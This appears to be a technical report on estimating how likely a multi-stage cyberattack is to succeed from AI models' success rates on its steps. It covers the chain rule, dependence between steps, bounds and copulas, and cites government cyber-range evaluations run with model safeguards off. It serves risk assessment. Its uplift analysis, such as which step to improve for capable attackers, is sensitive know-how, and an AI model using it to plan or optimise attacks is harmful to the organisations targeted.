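# Estimating whether a multi-stage attack succeeds from AI success rates on its steps

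## What is being estimated and why steps are measured

A multi-stage attack is a harmful task that succeeds only if the attacker gets through several stages. Someone attacking a company's network, for example, has to get in, gain wider access and reach a particular machine. AI developers and government institutes test how well AI systems do such work, but many of their tests cover one stage at a time. To estimate risk, one needs the probability that the whole attack succeeds. Calculating it from these tests means combining the success rates for each stage, and the result depends heavily on the method used to combine them.

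### The target quantity

The quantity to estimate is the probability that one attempt by a specific attacker, using a specific AI system against a specific target, completes every stage needed to reach the attacker's goal. This outcome is called *whole-chain success*, and each stage is a *step* that can succeed or fail. The attacker, system and target must all be specified because the probability depends on each of them. A criminal group and a hobbyist with the same AI system have different chances of success, and the same group has different chances against a small firm and a bank.

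The definition of an attempt also needs a limit on effort, because the same model can have different success rates under different limits. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models, illustrates this in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* with a model that has a 5% success rate on a budget of 2 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) and might reach 30% on a budget of 50 million.

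Risk models use the probability as one factor among four. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, build their estimates from the number of actors, the attempts each actor makes in a year, the chance that the whole sequence succeeds and the damage from each success:

expected annual harm = actors × attempts per actor × P(whole-chain success) × harm per success

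As an invented example, suppose a hundred groups each make five attempts a year, each attempt succeeds with probability 0.31, and each success does $1 million of damage. The model then gives 155 successes and $155 million of damage a year. Halving the success probability would halve the damage, so any percentage error in the whole-chain probability produces the same percentage error in the damage estimate.

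Some of that harm would occur without AI, so *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) computes expected harm with and without AI assistance and takes the difference. AI can increase that difference by adding attempts, making each attempt more likely to succeed, or making each success more damaging. Here, *uplift* means the increase in the attacker's probability of success. If the hundred groups would have succeeded 10% of the time without AI, the uplift is 21 percentage points, which adds $105 million a year in expected harm if the number of attempts stays the same.

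The success probability also depends on where the modeller starts the attempt. In some of the cyber risk models in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), preparatory stages succeed with certainty, because an attacker who fails at them never launches an attempt and so lowers the attempt count instead. Counting preparation as part of the attempt can give the same expected harm, but the success probability will differ, so readers need to know which convention each modeller chose before comparing success probabilities.

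### Why evaluators measure steps

An evaluator can estimate the whole-chain rate directly by building a simulated target, running the AI system against it many times and counting the successes. This requires no assumptions about the attack's internal structure, but it takes many runs when success is rare. Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024) point out in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* that the expected number of runs needed to see one success is 1 divided by the success probability. At a true rate of 1 in 1,000, that means about 1,000 full runs on average, and there is a 37% chance that the first 1,000 runs contain no success. A rate this low still matters to a risk assessor, because attackers who make 100,000 attempts a year would succeed about 100 times.

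Full runs are also expensive. On AISI's narrower cyber tasks, a run with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, which makes a thousand runs of one task affordable. Runs on simulated networks, which evaluators call *cyber ranges*, cost more. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra needed a median of 42.6 hours and $429 to solve Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range. A thousand runs at that rate would cost $429,000 and take almost five years if run one after another. The later GPT-6.2 Astra reduced the median to 15.4 hours and $168, but a thousand runs would still cost $168,000 to estimate one probability for one target.

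Besides being expensive, testing the full extent of a threat often raises legal and safety problems, so even end-to-end simulations rely on proxies, according to *Frontier Capability Assessments*, the Frontier Model Forum's survey of practice among AI developers. The survey contrasts these simulations with "bottleneck assessments", which test whether a model has one capability that experts think attackers lack. Bottleneck assessments are narrower and easier to repeat for each new model.

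Evaluators can learn a lot by dividing the attack into *milestones*, steps whose completion they can check and from which they can start a test run. If an attack has three steps, and an AI system completes each one time in ten once it gets there, the whole attack succeeds one time in a thousand. An evaluator who tests the steps separately expects to see a first success at each after about ten runs. That is about thirty short runs in total, compared with about a thousand full runs to see the whole attack succeed once. Testing the steps separately requires *prepared states*, starting points in which the earlier steps are already done. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) describe the method in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* as a response to the rarity of complete successes.

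Steps are also measured because benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) already exist, cost little to run and mostly measure narrow skills that match single steps. Murray, Barrett and colleagues chose them over expert red-teaming, in which specialists try to draw harmful behaviour out of a model, and over trials that compare people working with and without AI. They regard both as more comprehensive, but also as costly and soon out of date, because the findings apply to only one model.

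Successful completions of the whole attack are no longer always rare. In results from May 2026, AISI recorded 6 completions in 10 attempts by a version of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, on a 32-step range called The Last Ones, and 3 in 10 on a second range. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that by December GPT-6.2 Astra had solved Zero Energy in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to the end. For a strong model on one of these ranges, an evaluator can estimate the success rate by counting completed attacks. The estimate is still rough because 12 successes in 12 runs are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate as low as 78%.

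Step measurements remain useful where completions are few, as they are for weaker models and will be for harder ranges. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, never solved Zero Energy, and ten failures in ten runs would be compatible with any true success rate up to about 26%. NIST, the US standards agency, found that Kimi K3 completed the range The Last Ones once in ten attempts. A single completion gives little basis for comparing models, and average progress is more informative. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, and another model, GLM-5.2, reached step 11.

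### The chain rule

Suppose an evaluator has a rate for every step. The rule for combining them comes from elementary probability:

P(all) = P(1) × P(2 given 1) × P(3 given 1 and 2) × …

Here P(1) is the chance that the first step succeeds. Each later factor is a *conditional success probability*, the chance that a step succeeds given that all earlier steps have succeeded.

Suppose an attack has five steps with conditional success probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9. Of 1,000 attempts, 900 pass the first step, 720 the second, 432 the third, about 346 the fourth and about 311 the fifth, so the whole-chain success rate is about 0.31. Each probability is the number of attempts passing a step divided by the number entering it, and the number entering a step is the number that passed the one before. When the probabilities are multiplied, the intermediate counts cancel, leaving the number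 that passed the last step divided by the number that entered the first.

The chain rule is always exact, however the steps influence one another, because the conditional probabilities already include that influence. Anterola and colleagues make this point about their own model, which multiplies the success rates of successive attack phases. They define each rate as conditional on all earlier phases, so they don't need the Markov assumption that only the most recent state of the attack affects what comes next.

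Evaluators often have step scores rather than conditional success rates. A *step score* is the share of test runs in which an AI system completes a given step, or a benchmark task standing in for it. If the test did not account for how the earlier steps went, the score is an unconditional rate. Multiplying such scores is the *product rule under independence*, which gives the right answer if success at one step carries no information about success at another. Rates of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9 multiply to about 0.31 whether or not they are conditional. That product is the attack's probability of success if each rate is conditional on success at the earlier steps, but an approximation of unknown quality if the rates are unconditional.

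The approximation can fail because only attempts that succeeded at every earlier step reach a late one, and they may have succeeded because the target was poorly defended. Suppose the third step succeeds in 60% of cases across all targets but in 75% of cases where the first two steps succeeded. The factor for that step is then 0.75, and if the other four factors stay the same, the whole-chain rate is 0.39. Steps that tend to succeed together show *positive dependence*. Success at early steps can also make later steps less likely to succeed, for instance if the early steps leave traces that alert defenders.

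A model can therefore have the right formula and still give a wrong estimate because its inputs are wrong. Anterola and colleagues concede that they neglect correlation between stages and do not adjust the phase rates for the type of attacker. Their definition requires conditional probabilities, but they use illustrative values they chose themselves.

### Long products

Five steps are few. The Last Ones has 32, and over a chain of that length small differences in the step rate turn into large differences in the result. If every step has the same conditional success probability, the whole-chain rates are:

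| Rate at each step | Five steps | Thirty steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 33% | 0.1% |
| 0.90 | 59% | 4% |
| 0.95 | 77% | 21% |
| 0.99 | 95% | 74% |

Raising the success rate on each of thirty steps from 0.90 to 0.95 raises the whole chain's success rate about fivefold, from 4% to 21%. An evaluator who runs each step twenty times would expect to see only one more success per step, 19 instead of 18. Højmark and colleagues note that when AI systems work through long tasks, a slight fall in the error rate can likewise raise overall performance dramatically, which may look from outside as if a new ability has suddenly emerged.

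Random error distorts the estimate less than the table suggests. Suppose thirty steps all have a true success rate of 0.90 and an evaluator runs each of them twenty times. Most of the individual scores will fall between 0.8 and 1, but scores that are too high partly cancel scores that are too low, so the product will typically be between about 3% and 6%, compared with a true value of about 4%. Errors that push every score in the same direction do not cancel, so if the tests are a little easier than the real steps and each score comes out five points too high, the estimate is five times the true value.

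### Where a step score and a chain-rule factor differ

Such systematic errors arise when the test and the attack differ in their starting state, the number of tries allowed, the attacker, or the target.

AISI's December test shows how much a starting state can matter. Help Net Security explains that a fault in Zero Energy's router let the models reach protected internal services without first compromising the machines on the network's edge. The perfect scores therefore leave out the opening part of the attack. If an attacker completed that part half the time and always completed the rest, the whole-chain rate would be 50%. AISI plans to test two starting positions in the next version, one outside the network and one inside. Prepared states may also differ in subtler ways from those an AI system would reach on its own. Evaluators may leave things tidier than the system would, or omit something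 useful that it would have learned on the way. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues use the term "transport assumption" for the premise that success rates from prepared states are at least as high as those in deployment, and they stress that the tests do not check it.

A step score may be based on a different number of tries than an attacker would get. Step scores usually report single runs, but an attacker who fails may be able to try again. In the five-step example, two independent tries at the third step would raise its success rate from 0.6 to 0.84 and the whole-chain rate from 0.31 to 0.44. Conversely, a benchmark that counts a task as solved if any of several runs succeeds will overestimate the success rate of an attacker who gets only one chance before an alarm goes off. The token budget for each run also matters. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model completed The Last Ones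 with less than 30 million tokens. The same publication distinguishes between spending a budget on one long attempt, which leaves room to explore and fix mistakes, and splitting it across several shorter ones, so the total number of tokens does not by itself show how many tries a score represents.

Success rates also depend on the attacker and the target. AISI ran its December test with the models' safeguards switched off and no human defenders, on a small network without the cloud services that most organisations use. Each of those conditions makes the test different from an attack on a real company. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. But the models also worked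 alone, and AISI thinks that a human guiding them could improve the results. The target matters for individual skills too. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026), by Irregular, a firm that tests AI models for security risks, gives the model a score of 52% for evasion but reports no successful attacks against fully hardened targets. An analyst who uses 0.52 for the evasion step of an attack on such a target is using a rate from easier targets.

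## Dependence between steps and the bounds it allows

Even when every step score comes from the right attacker, target, starting state and number of tries, multiplying the scores assumes that the steps are independent. If they are not, the same scores are compatible with a wide range of success rates for the whole chain. An analyst can calculate that range exactly, and can narrow it by learning how the steps depend on each other.

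### What independence claims and what breaks it

Two steps are independent if the share of attempts that would pass both equals the product of the shares that would pass each. An attempt that fails the first step never reaches the second, so the second step's unconditional success rate is the share that would pass if evaluators started every attempt there, including those that would have failed the first step.

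Steps that need quite different techniques can still be dependent, and how strongly depends on which attempts the analyst counts. When one attacker makes many attempts on one target, the attempts may differ mainly by luck, and the steps may be close to independent. Across many attackers and targets, the same steps can be strongly dependent, because passing the first step is evidence that the attacker is skilled or the target is weak.

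An attacker's skill and a target's weakness are *shared causes*, hidden factors that affect several steps. Skilled attackers do better at most steps, and a company that neglects its security tends to be weak in several places. An AI model's systematic blind spots are also a shared cause, because a model that consistently misreads one type of system will struggle at every step involving that system. All three make successes cluster in the same attempts.

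Engineers have long faced this problem with machines, whose parts can fail together. Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues (2004), in *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis*, list fire, flooding and vibration among the causes that can disable several components at once, and note that such failures often outweigh random ones. They also suggest that parts from a single vendor with the same repair history may be closer to perfectly dependent than to independent. The five steps of an attack resemble such parts when one AI model carries them all out, though less so if the steps call for different abilities.

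Steps can also affect each other directly. Something the attacker learns at the first step may make the third easier, which again produces positive dependence. Limited resources have the opposite effect, since an attacker who spends most of a token budget getting in has less left for later steps. Joag-Dev and Proschan show in *Negative Association of Random Variables with Applications* that drawing from a limited stock without replacement produces negative dependence. For example, drawing an ace from a full pack lowers the chance that the next card is an ace from 4 in 52 to 3 in 51.

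### Bounds that hold under any dependence

In 1,000 attempts at the five-step attack, with success rates of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9, the numbers that would fail at each step are 100, 200, 400, 200 and 100, which add up to 1,000. If no attempt would fail at more than one step, every attempt fails at exactly one and the attack never succeeds. If all the other failures fall among the 400 attempts that would fail at the third step, the remaining 600 pass every step. The whole-chain success rate can therefore be anywhere from 0 to 0.6, and the product of the step rates, 0.31, is one value in that range.

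For n steps with rates p₁ to pₙ, the general rule is:

max(0, p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ P(whole-chain success) ≤ lowest of p₁, …, pₙ

The upper bound holds because an attempt that passes every step must pass the hardest one. For the lower bound, an attempt that fails must fail at least one step, so the share of attempts that fail is at most the sum of the steps' failure rates, which is n − (p₁ + … + pₙ). Subtracting that from 1 gives the formula. These limits are called the *Fréchet bounds*, after Maurice Fréchet, whom Ferson and colleagues credit with proving in 1935 that no tighter limits can be derived from the separate rates alone.

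How much the bounds reveal depends on the rates and the number of steps:

| Chain | Lower bound | Product | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-step example | 0 | 0.31 | 0.60 |
| Five steps at 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| Thirty steps at 0.90 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.90 |
| Thirty steps at 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.99 |

The lower bound is above zero only if the steps' failure rates add up to less than 1. The upper bound falls only when a new step is harder than all the others, while the product of the success rates keeps shrinking as steps are added. For thirty steps that each succeed at a rate of 0.90, the true rate could be more than twenty times the product.

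The upper bound is more useful for ruling out risk. If attackers pass one unavoidable step at most 2% of the time, the whole attack succeeds at most 2% of the time, whatever happens at the other steps, so a bottleneck assessment can support a conclusion about the whole attack. But the 2% has to be the rate that applies in the attack. If it was measured from a prepared state that leaves out information a real attacker would bring from earlier steps, the true upper bound may be higher.

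### When the product is a lower bound

An analyst who knows only the direction of the dependence can discard part of the range. For two positively dependent events, Ferson and colleagues put the probability that both occur between the product of their rates and the lower rate. For two negatively dependent events, the product is the upper limit. The first two steps of the example, at 0.9 and 0.8, would both succeed between 72% and 80% of the time under positive dependence and between 70% and 72% under negative dependence.

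With three or more steps, multiplying the steps' success rates can give the wrong success rate for the whole attack even if every pair of steps is independent. For example, a three-step attack might have four equally common kinds of attempt, one that fails at every step and three that each pass a different pair of steps. Every step then succeeds half the time, and any two steps are independent. The product of the three rates is one in eight, but no attempt passes all three steps.

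A stronger condition called *association* rules out such cases. Esary, Proschan and Walkup proved in *A Multivariate Notion of Association, with a Reliability Application* (1966) that if steps are associated, the chance that all of them succeed is at least the product of their success rates. The general theory appeared in *Association of Random Variables, with Applications* (1967).

The definition of association compares two rules for scoring an attempt, such as "one point for each step passed" and "one point if steps two and four both succeed". Any rule is allowed if passing an extra step never lowers the score. The steps are associated if no two such rules give scores with negative covariance, which would mean that attempts scoring high under one rule tend to score low under the other.

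The product bound comes from taking two rules, one that gives a point if the first step succeeds and one that gives a point if all the later steps succeed. Their covariance is not negative, so the chance of passing every step is at least the first step's rate multiplied by the chance of passing all the rest. Repeating the argument for the remaining steps shows that the chance is at least the product of all the rates. For the five-step example, association narrows the range from 0–0.6 to 0.31–0.6. If each rate could be wrong by 0.05 in either direction, the range would be 0.22–0.65.

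Two results from Esary and colleagues let an analyst establish association without checking every pair of scoring rules, which would be impossible. Independent quantities are associated, and so are any outcomes that never fall as associated quantities rise. The steps are therefore associated if attacker skill, target weakness and luck at each step vary independently, and more of any of them never hurts the attacker at any step. In practice, the analyst can list the causes and check whether any of them helps at one step but hurts at another.

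An attack violates this condition if something that helps at one step hurts at another. Suppose half the attackers succeed 90% of the time at the first of two steps and 50% at the second, while the other half have these rates reversed. Each step succeeds 70% of the time on average, and multiplying the averages gives 49%, but every attacker's true chance of completing both steps is 45%. Targets can differ this way too, if some companies spend heavily on keeping intruders out and others on limiting what intruders can do inside. A fast, noisy approach may get through early steps but set off alarms that block later ones. Even causes that help at every step can break the condition if they are linked to each other, as when the most skilled groups choose the best-defended targets.

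Esary and colleagues call their reliability bound conservative because, for a safety engineer, a lower bound on the chance that everything works is a cautious estimate. In an attack, everything working means that the attack succeeds, so the same bound gives the lowest risk consistent with the step rates. An analyst who multiplies the rates of positively dependent steps is therefore optimistic about safety.

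### A worked example of a shared cause

Suppose an attack has five steps, and half of all attackers succeed at each with probability 0.9, while the other half succeed at each with probability 0.5. For any one attacker the steps are independent. The average rate at every step is 0.7, and an analyst who multiplies the averages gets 0.7⁵, or 0.17. But the stronger attackers complete the chain with probability 0.9⁵, or 0.59, and the weaker ones with probability 0.5⁵, or 0.03. The average of those two figures is 0.31, almost double the analyst's estimate. (This happens to match the product in the running example, which has different step rates.)

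Following 10,000 attempts shows where the difference comes from:

| Step | Stronger attackers who pass | Weaker attackers who pass | Share of those reaching the step who pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,500 | 2,500 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 4,050 | 1,250 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 3,645 | 625 | 0.81 |
| 4 | 3,281 | 312 | 0.84 |
| 5 | 2,952 | 156 | 0.87 |

The success rate rises because weaker attackers drop out, not because any step gets easier for anyone. This effect can also make failure rates fall over the course of a long task. The last column contains the conditional success probabilities that the chain rule requires, and multiplying them gives the correct 0.31.

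For two steps, multiplying the average rates underestimates the true success rate by the variance of the rate across attackers. Here the true rate is 0.49 + 0.04 = 0.53. The relative error grows with the length of the chain. Over thirty steps, the stronger attackers succeed about 4% of the time and the weaker ones almost never, for an average of about 2%. Multiplying the average rates gives roughly 1 in 44,000, which is too low by a factor of more than 900.

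The error can also make an analyst misjudge which kind of AI assistance matters more. Suppose one AI system raises the weaker group's rate at each step from 0.5 to 0.7, and another raises the stronger group's rate from 0.9 to 0.98. The second system raises the true whole-chain rate more, by 16 percentage points to 0.47, compared with 7 points to 0.38 for the first. Multiplying the average step rates gives the opposite order, because the first system raises the average from 0.7 to 0.8 and the product from 0.17 to 0.33, while the second raises the average only to 0.74 and the product to 0.22.

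Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a hidden yes-or-no factor decides every outcome. If the factor is present in one campaign in a hundred, each of two milestones succeeds 1% of the time when tested in fresh campaigns. Multiplying these rates gives 1 in 10,000, but the two-milestone attack succeeds 1 time in 100 because the same campaigns pass both milestones. The researchers' risk bound therefore requires a limit on the success rate that holds whatever has happened so far in the campaign, not just a limit on the average rate.

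More moderate variation has a smaller effect. In the running example, suppose half the attackers have rates 0.1 higher at every step and half have rates 0.1 lower. The average step rates are still 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9, but the whole-chain rate is 0.36 instead of 0.31.

### When the analyst is the one who is uncertain

The same arithmetic applies if every attacker is identical and the analyst doesn't know how good they are. Suppose an AI system's success rate is either 0.9 at all five steps or 0.5 at all five, and the analyst considers both equally likely. The expected whole-chain rate is again 0.31.

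Analysts usually handle uncertainty like this with a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a value for each uncertain quantity and calculates the result, thousands of times over. If the simulation draws each step's rate separately, it will mix rates of 0.9 and 0.5 within the same trial, which the analyst believes is impossible, and the average result will be 0.17. It will also understate the chance of the worst case. The analyst believes there is a 50% chance that the attack succeeds more than half the time, but with separate draws this happens only when all five rates come out at 0.9, which is 1 trial in 32.

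Nuclear-risk analysts call this effect the *state-of-knowledge correlation*, and it is associated with the work of Apostolakis and Kaplan. It arises when analysts estimate several probabilities from the same information. For instance, the failure rates of all the pumps in a plant may come from one set of records, so if the estimate is too low for one pump, it is too low for all of them. *Treatment of Parameter and Model Uncertainty for Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2008), from EPRI, the US electricity industry's research institute, recommends drawing one value per trial and using it for every pump. Drawing a separate value for each pump makes the calculated mean and the spread around it too low. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, tells plant operators to include the effect in their calculations or justify leaving it out as negligible.

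The effect of this correlation is often small in nuclear plants. EPRI reports that it raised the estimated frequency of reactor core damage by less than 10% in several sample models. But a plant's total risk is the sum of many accident sequences, most of which may involve no correlated parts. When a sequence does need several similar parts to fail, the effect can be large, as with simultaneous valve ruptures, and it grows with the number of correlated parts. With moderately uncertain failure rates, sequences that need two correlated failures can make up about 18% of total risk before correlation raises the total by 10%. For sequences that need three, the figure is about 3%. The estimate for an attack chain is a single product, and all its factors may share the same error, so the small effects in plant models are weak evidence that the effect on an attack estimate is small.

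AI scores on different steps can share many errors. The benchmark tasks may all be easier than real targets, the evaluators may have given the model poor tools throughout, or one expert may have translated every score into a real-world rate. If the five rates in the running example are all 0.1 too high or all 0.1 too low, with equal probability, the expected whole-chain rate is 0.36, the same as when the attackers themselves differed. Random error from a limited number of test runs varies separately from step to step, so an analyst can draw the shared error once per trial and the random error separately for each step. Sampling one expert at a time, as Murray and colleagues do in their cyber risk models, also preserves some of the correlation, because it keeps an optimist's figures for different steps together.

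Over many attempts by a large population of attackers, the differences between attackers average out, but an error in the analyst's beliefs biases the estimate for every attempt in the same direction.

### Ways to model the dependence

The most direct method is to condition on the shared cause. The analyst divides attempts into groups by that cause, multiplies the step rates within each group, and averages the products, weighted by group size. Averaging the step rates before multiplying them would bring back the error of assuming independence. With two groups and five steps, the method takes ten success rates and an estimate of the share of attempts in each group. An evaluator could get the rates by testing the same AI system on weakly and strongly defended targets, or with novice and expert operators. The group sizes have to come from elsewhere, such as surveys of real companies or intelligence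 about attackers. The method also assumes that steps are independent within each group. If skill still varies widely among the "experts", some dependence remains and the estimate will usually be too low.

A *Bayesian network* can represent several causes together, along with direct influences between steps. It is a diagram with arrows from causes to effects and a table for each item giving its probabilities for every combination of its direct causes. Arrows from target weakness to all five steps represent a shared cause, and arrows from "alarm raised" to the later steps represent defenders responding. Murray and colleagues build their cyber risk models as Bayesian networks, with numbers from historical cases, threat intelligence and expert estimates.

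Leaving arrows out of the network reduces the number of probabilities it needs. Describing thirty pass-or-fail steps with no restrictions would take more than a billion. If each step depends only on attacker skill and target weakness, each with two levels, 122 are enough. But omitting an arrow means assuming that one variable does not directly affect another. If the steps have no shared causes and no arrows between them, the network gives the same answer as multiplying their success rates.

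An analyst who cannot name the causes can use a *copula*, a function that combines separate rates into a joint probability without changing them. One common version gives each attempt a hidden score for every step, drawn from a bell curve. The step succeeds if its score exceeds a threshold, which the analyst sets to match the step's rate. The analyst also chooses how strongly the scores correlate. In the running example, a correlation of 0 gives the product of the rates, 0.31. A correlation of 0.5 between every pair of scores gives about 0.47, and a correlation of 1 gives the upper bound, 0.6.

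A copula needs few numbers, but they are hard to interpret. Ferson and colleagues compare two definitions of the correlation between events, for events with probabilities of 0.29 and 0.22. If the events were independent, both would happen 6.4% of the time. With a correlation of 0.2, one definition gives 10.1% and the other 7.0%, so an expert's statement that "the correlation is about 0.2" is ambiguous without the definition. Some correlations are also impossible. Under the ordinary statistical definition, two steps with success rates of 0.9 and 0.8 cannot have a correlation above 0.67, because one fails more often than the other. Estimating a copula from evidence requires records of which steps succeeded together in the same attempts or on the same targets.

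Average step scores do not show whether the steps succeed on the same targets. Suppose evaluators test two steps on the same 100 targets, and each step succeeds on 50. If the successes are on the same 50 targets, an attacker who has to pass both steps will succeed on half the targets. If they are on different targets, the attacker will never succeed. The published scores are 50% and 50% in both cases. More test runs would make each score more precise but would not help distinguish the two cases.

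Evaluators could often learn more by publishing results for each target. Suppose they test all five steps on every target, starting each step from a prepared state. The share of targets on which all five tests succeed is then an unbiased estimate of the whole-chain rate, even with one run per step, as long as the steps are independent within each target. This estimate accounts for the dependence that arises because some targets are weaker than others. It can't be calculated from benchmarks that test different skills on unrelated tasks, because those tasks have no targets in common.

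Testing steps separately misses some kinds of dependence, even when the tests share targets. Each test starts from a prepared state, so the attacker carries no information forward from earlier steps and has used up no resources. To measure those effects, evaluators need runs that continue from one step to the next. If an AI system works alone in every test, the results also provide no evidence about how a human attacker's skill would affect several steps at once.

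## Weakest-link and compensatory models

Apart from how steps depend on each other, an estimate must account for how far strength at one step can make up for weakness at another. In a *weakest-link model*, the worst step determines the result, while in a *compensatory model*, strong steps offset weak ones. Evaluators use weakest-link reasoning when they judge an AI model safe because it lacks one necessary skill, and compensatory reasoning when they average its scores across tests.

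### The minimum, the product and the means

The simplest weakest-link rule takes the lowest rate, and the simplest compensatory rule takes the arithmetic mean. With rates of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9, the minimum is 0.6 and the mean is 0.8. Both belong to a family called *generalized means*, which share one formula:

M = ((p₁ʳ + p₂ʳ + … + pₙʳ) ÷ n)^(1/r)

Lowering the exponent r gives low rates more weight. Setting r to 1 gives the arithmetic mean. As r approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of the n rates and equals 0.79 here. At r = −10 the result is 0.70, and it approaches the lowest rate as r falls further.

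Economists use the same formula to describe how inputs combine into output. They usually work with the *elasticity of substitution*, 1/(1 − r), which measures how easily one input can replace another. It is infinite for the arithmetic mean, 1 for the geometric mean and 0 for the minimum. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future AI*, use the term "weak links" for elasticities below 1. In *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation might affect the economy, a lower elasticity means that the tasks AI can't yet do limit output more.

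The elasticity also determines whether the estimate falls to 0 when one step is impossible. If the third step's rate falls from 0.6 to 0, the minimum, the product and the geometric mean all fall to 0, but the arithmetic mean falls only to 0.68. Any generalized mean with an elasticity above 1 would also wrongly stay above 0 here, even though the attack cannot succeed.

Of these results, only the product generally gives the probability that the whole chain succeeds, provided the rates are conditional or the steps are independent. The minimum is the upper bound on that probability. Every other generalized mean exceeds the minimum unless all the rates are equal, so it can't be the whole-chain probability. These other means may help to rank AI systems, but they don't give a chance of success. The arithmetic mean is, however, the average share of steps an attacker would pass if evaluators started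 a test at every step.

The minimum and the means also depend on how finely the analyst divides the attack. Suppose the third step is really two steps that each succeed 77% of the time. Counting them separately leaves the product at 0.31 but raises the minimum from 0.60 to 0.77 and the arithmetic mean from 0.80 to 0.82, although the attack is no easier.

### Which step is worth improving

The choice of rule changes which improvements matter:

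| Rule | Current result | Third step raised from 0.6 to 0.8 | First step raised from 0.9 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Product | 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.35 |
| Geometric mean | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.82 |

Under the product rule, a small gain at step i raises the whole-chain probability P by P/pᵢ times that gain, so improving the weakest step raises P the most. A gain of one percentage point raises P by 0.52 points at the third step, 0.39 at the second or fourth, and 0.35 at the first or last. Raising the third step, the weakest, by 20 points lifts P to 0.41, while splitting the same 20 points between the two 0.9 steps, which makes both certain, lifts it only to 0.38.

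That ranking assumes that raising the success rate by one percentage point takes the same effort at every step. If a point at the third step takes an attacker twice as much effort as a point at the first, the attacker gains more per unit of effort by improving the first. Raising any one rate by a given proportion, such as 10%, raises the product by the same proportion.

Under a strict minimum, improving the other four steps does not change the estimate. Raising the third step's success rate increases the estimate until that rate reaches 0.8, where it ties with the second and fourth. After that, all three have to improve together. An analyst who relies on the minimum could therefore overlook a large change in risk. If AI made every step except the third certain to succeed, the minimum would stay at 0.6, but the product would almost double, from 0.31 to 0.6.

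By the same arithmetic, defenders who can cut one step's success rate by a fixed amount gain most by choosing the hardest step. Cutting the third step's rate from 0.6 to 0.4 lowers the whole-chain rate to 0.21, while cutting the first from 0.9 to 0.7 lowers it to 0.24. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) give similar advice in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, on the grounds that defending every stage equally is often impossible.

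The target of an attack may have weak links of its own. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that weak links delay the economic benefits of AI but may speed up the risks, because damaging a single link can do great harm. One of his examples is an attack on the financial system. In a risk model, this effect belongs in the estimate of harm from each successful attack, because it doesn't make success more likely.

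### The O-ring model

The best-known economic model built on a product of task qualities comes from Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*. He named it after the component whose malfunction destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. A firm's product requires n tasks, and a worker's skill, q, is the expected share of the product's maximum value that remains after the worker has done one of them. Expected output is:

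E(y) = kᵅ × (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ) × n × B

Here k is capital, α sets how strongly output responds to capital, and B is output per worker when everyone works perfectly with one unit of capital. Kremer assumes that workers' mistakes are independent, so the part in brackets is the product rule under independence.

A skill of 0.95 can mean that a worker ruins the product 5% of the time or always reduces its value by 5%. The difference doesn't matter to a firm that cares only about average output, but it matters for attacks. If each step either works or fails completely, multiplying the steps' scores gives the probability that the whole chain succeeds. If a poorly executed step only reduces what the attacker gains, multiplying the scores gives an expected share of the maximum gain, and the chance of gaining something may be much higher.

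Because skills multiply, improving one worker is worth more when the others are good. In a five-step attack, raising the success rate on one step from 0.6 to 0.8 adds 13 percentage points to the overall success rate for a group that succeeds 90% of the time at each of the other four steps, but only about 1 point for a group that succeeds half the time at each. Under the product rule, AI help with a single step gives far more uplift to capable groups than to weak ones.

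The same property leads firms with skilled staff to bid the most for more skilled staff, so workers of similar skill end up together. Suppose two workers succeed 90% of the time and two succeed 50% of the time, and each job needs two people. Pairing workers of equal skill gives success rates of 81% and 25%, an average of 53%, while mixed pairs succeed only 45% of the time. If attack groups recruit in this way, members' skills at different steps will be positively dependent, and multiplying the average success rates for the steps will underestimate how often attacks succeed.

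Kremer also considers production in stages, where a mistake destroys all the work done so far. Firms assign their best workers to the last stages, where mistakes waste the most work. An attacker with one strong AI system and several weaker ones would have a similar reason to save the strong one for late steps. The order of the systems would not by itself change the product of their success rates, but it would change how much effort each failure wastes.

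In Kremer's basic model, quantity can't replace quality, so two mediocre chefs can't replace one good one. Kremer notes an exception when one worker stands by in case another fails at a critical task. The better the main worker is, the less a skilled backup adds. In an attack, people or AI systems can substitute for each other within a step, even when success still requires every step.

### Effort that moves to the remaining steps

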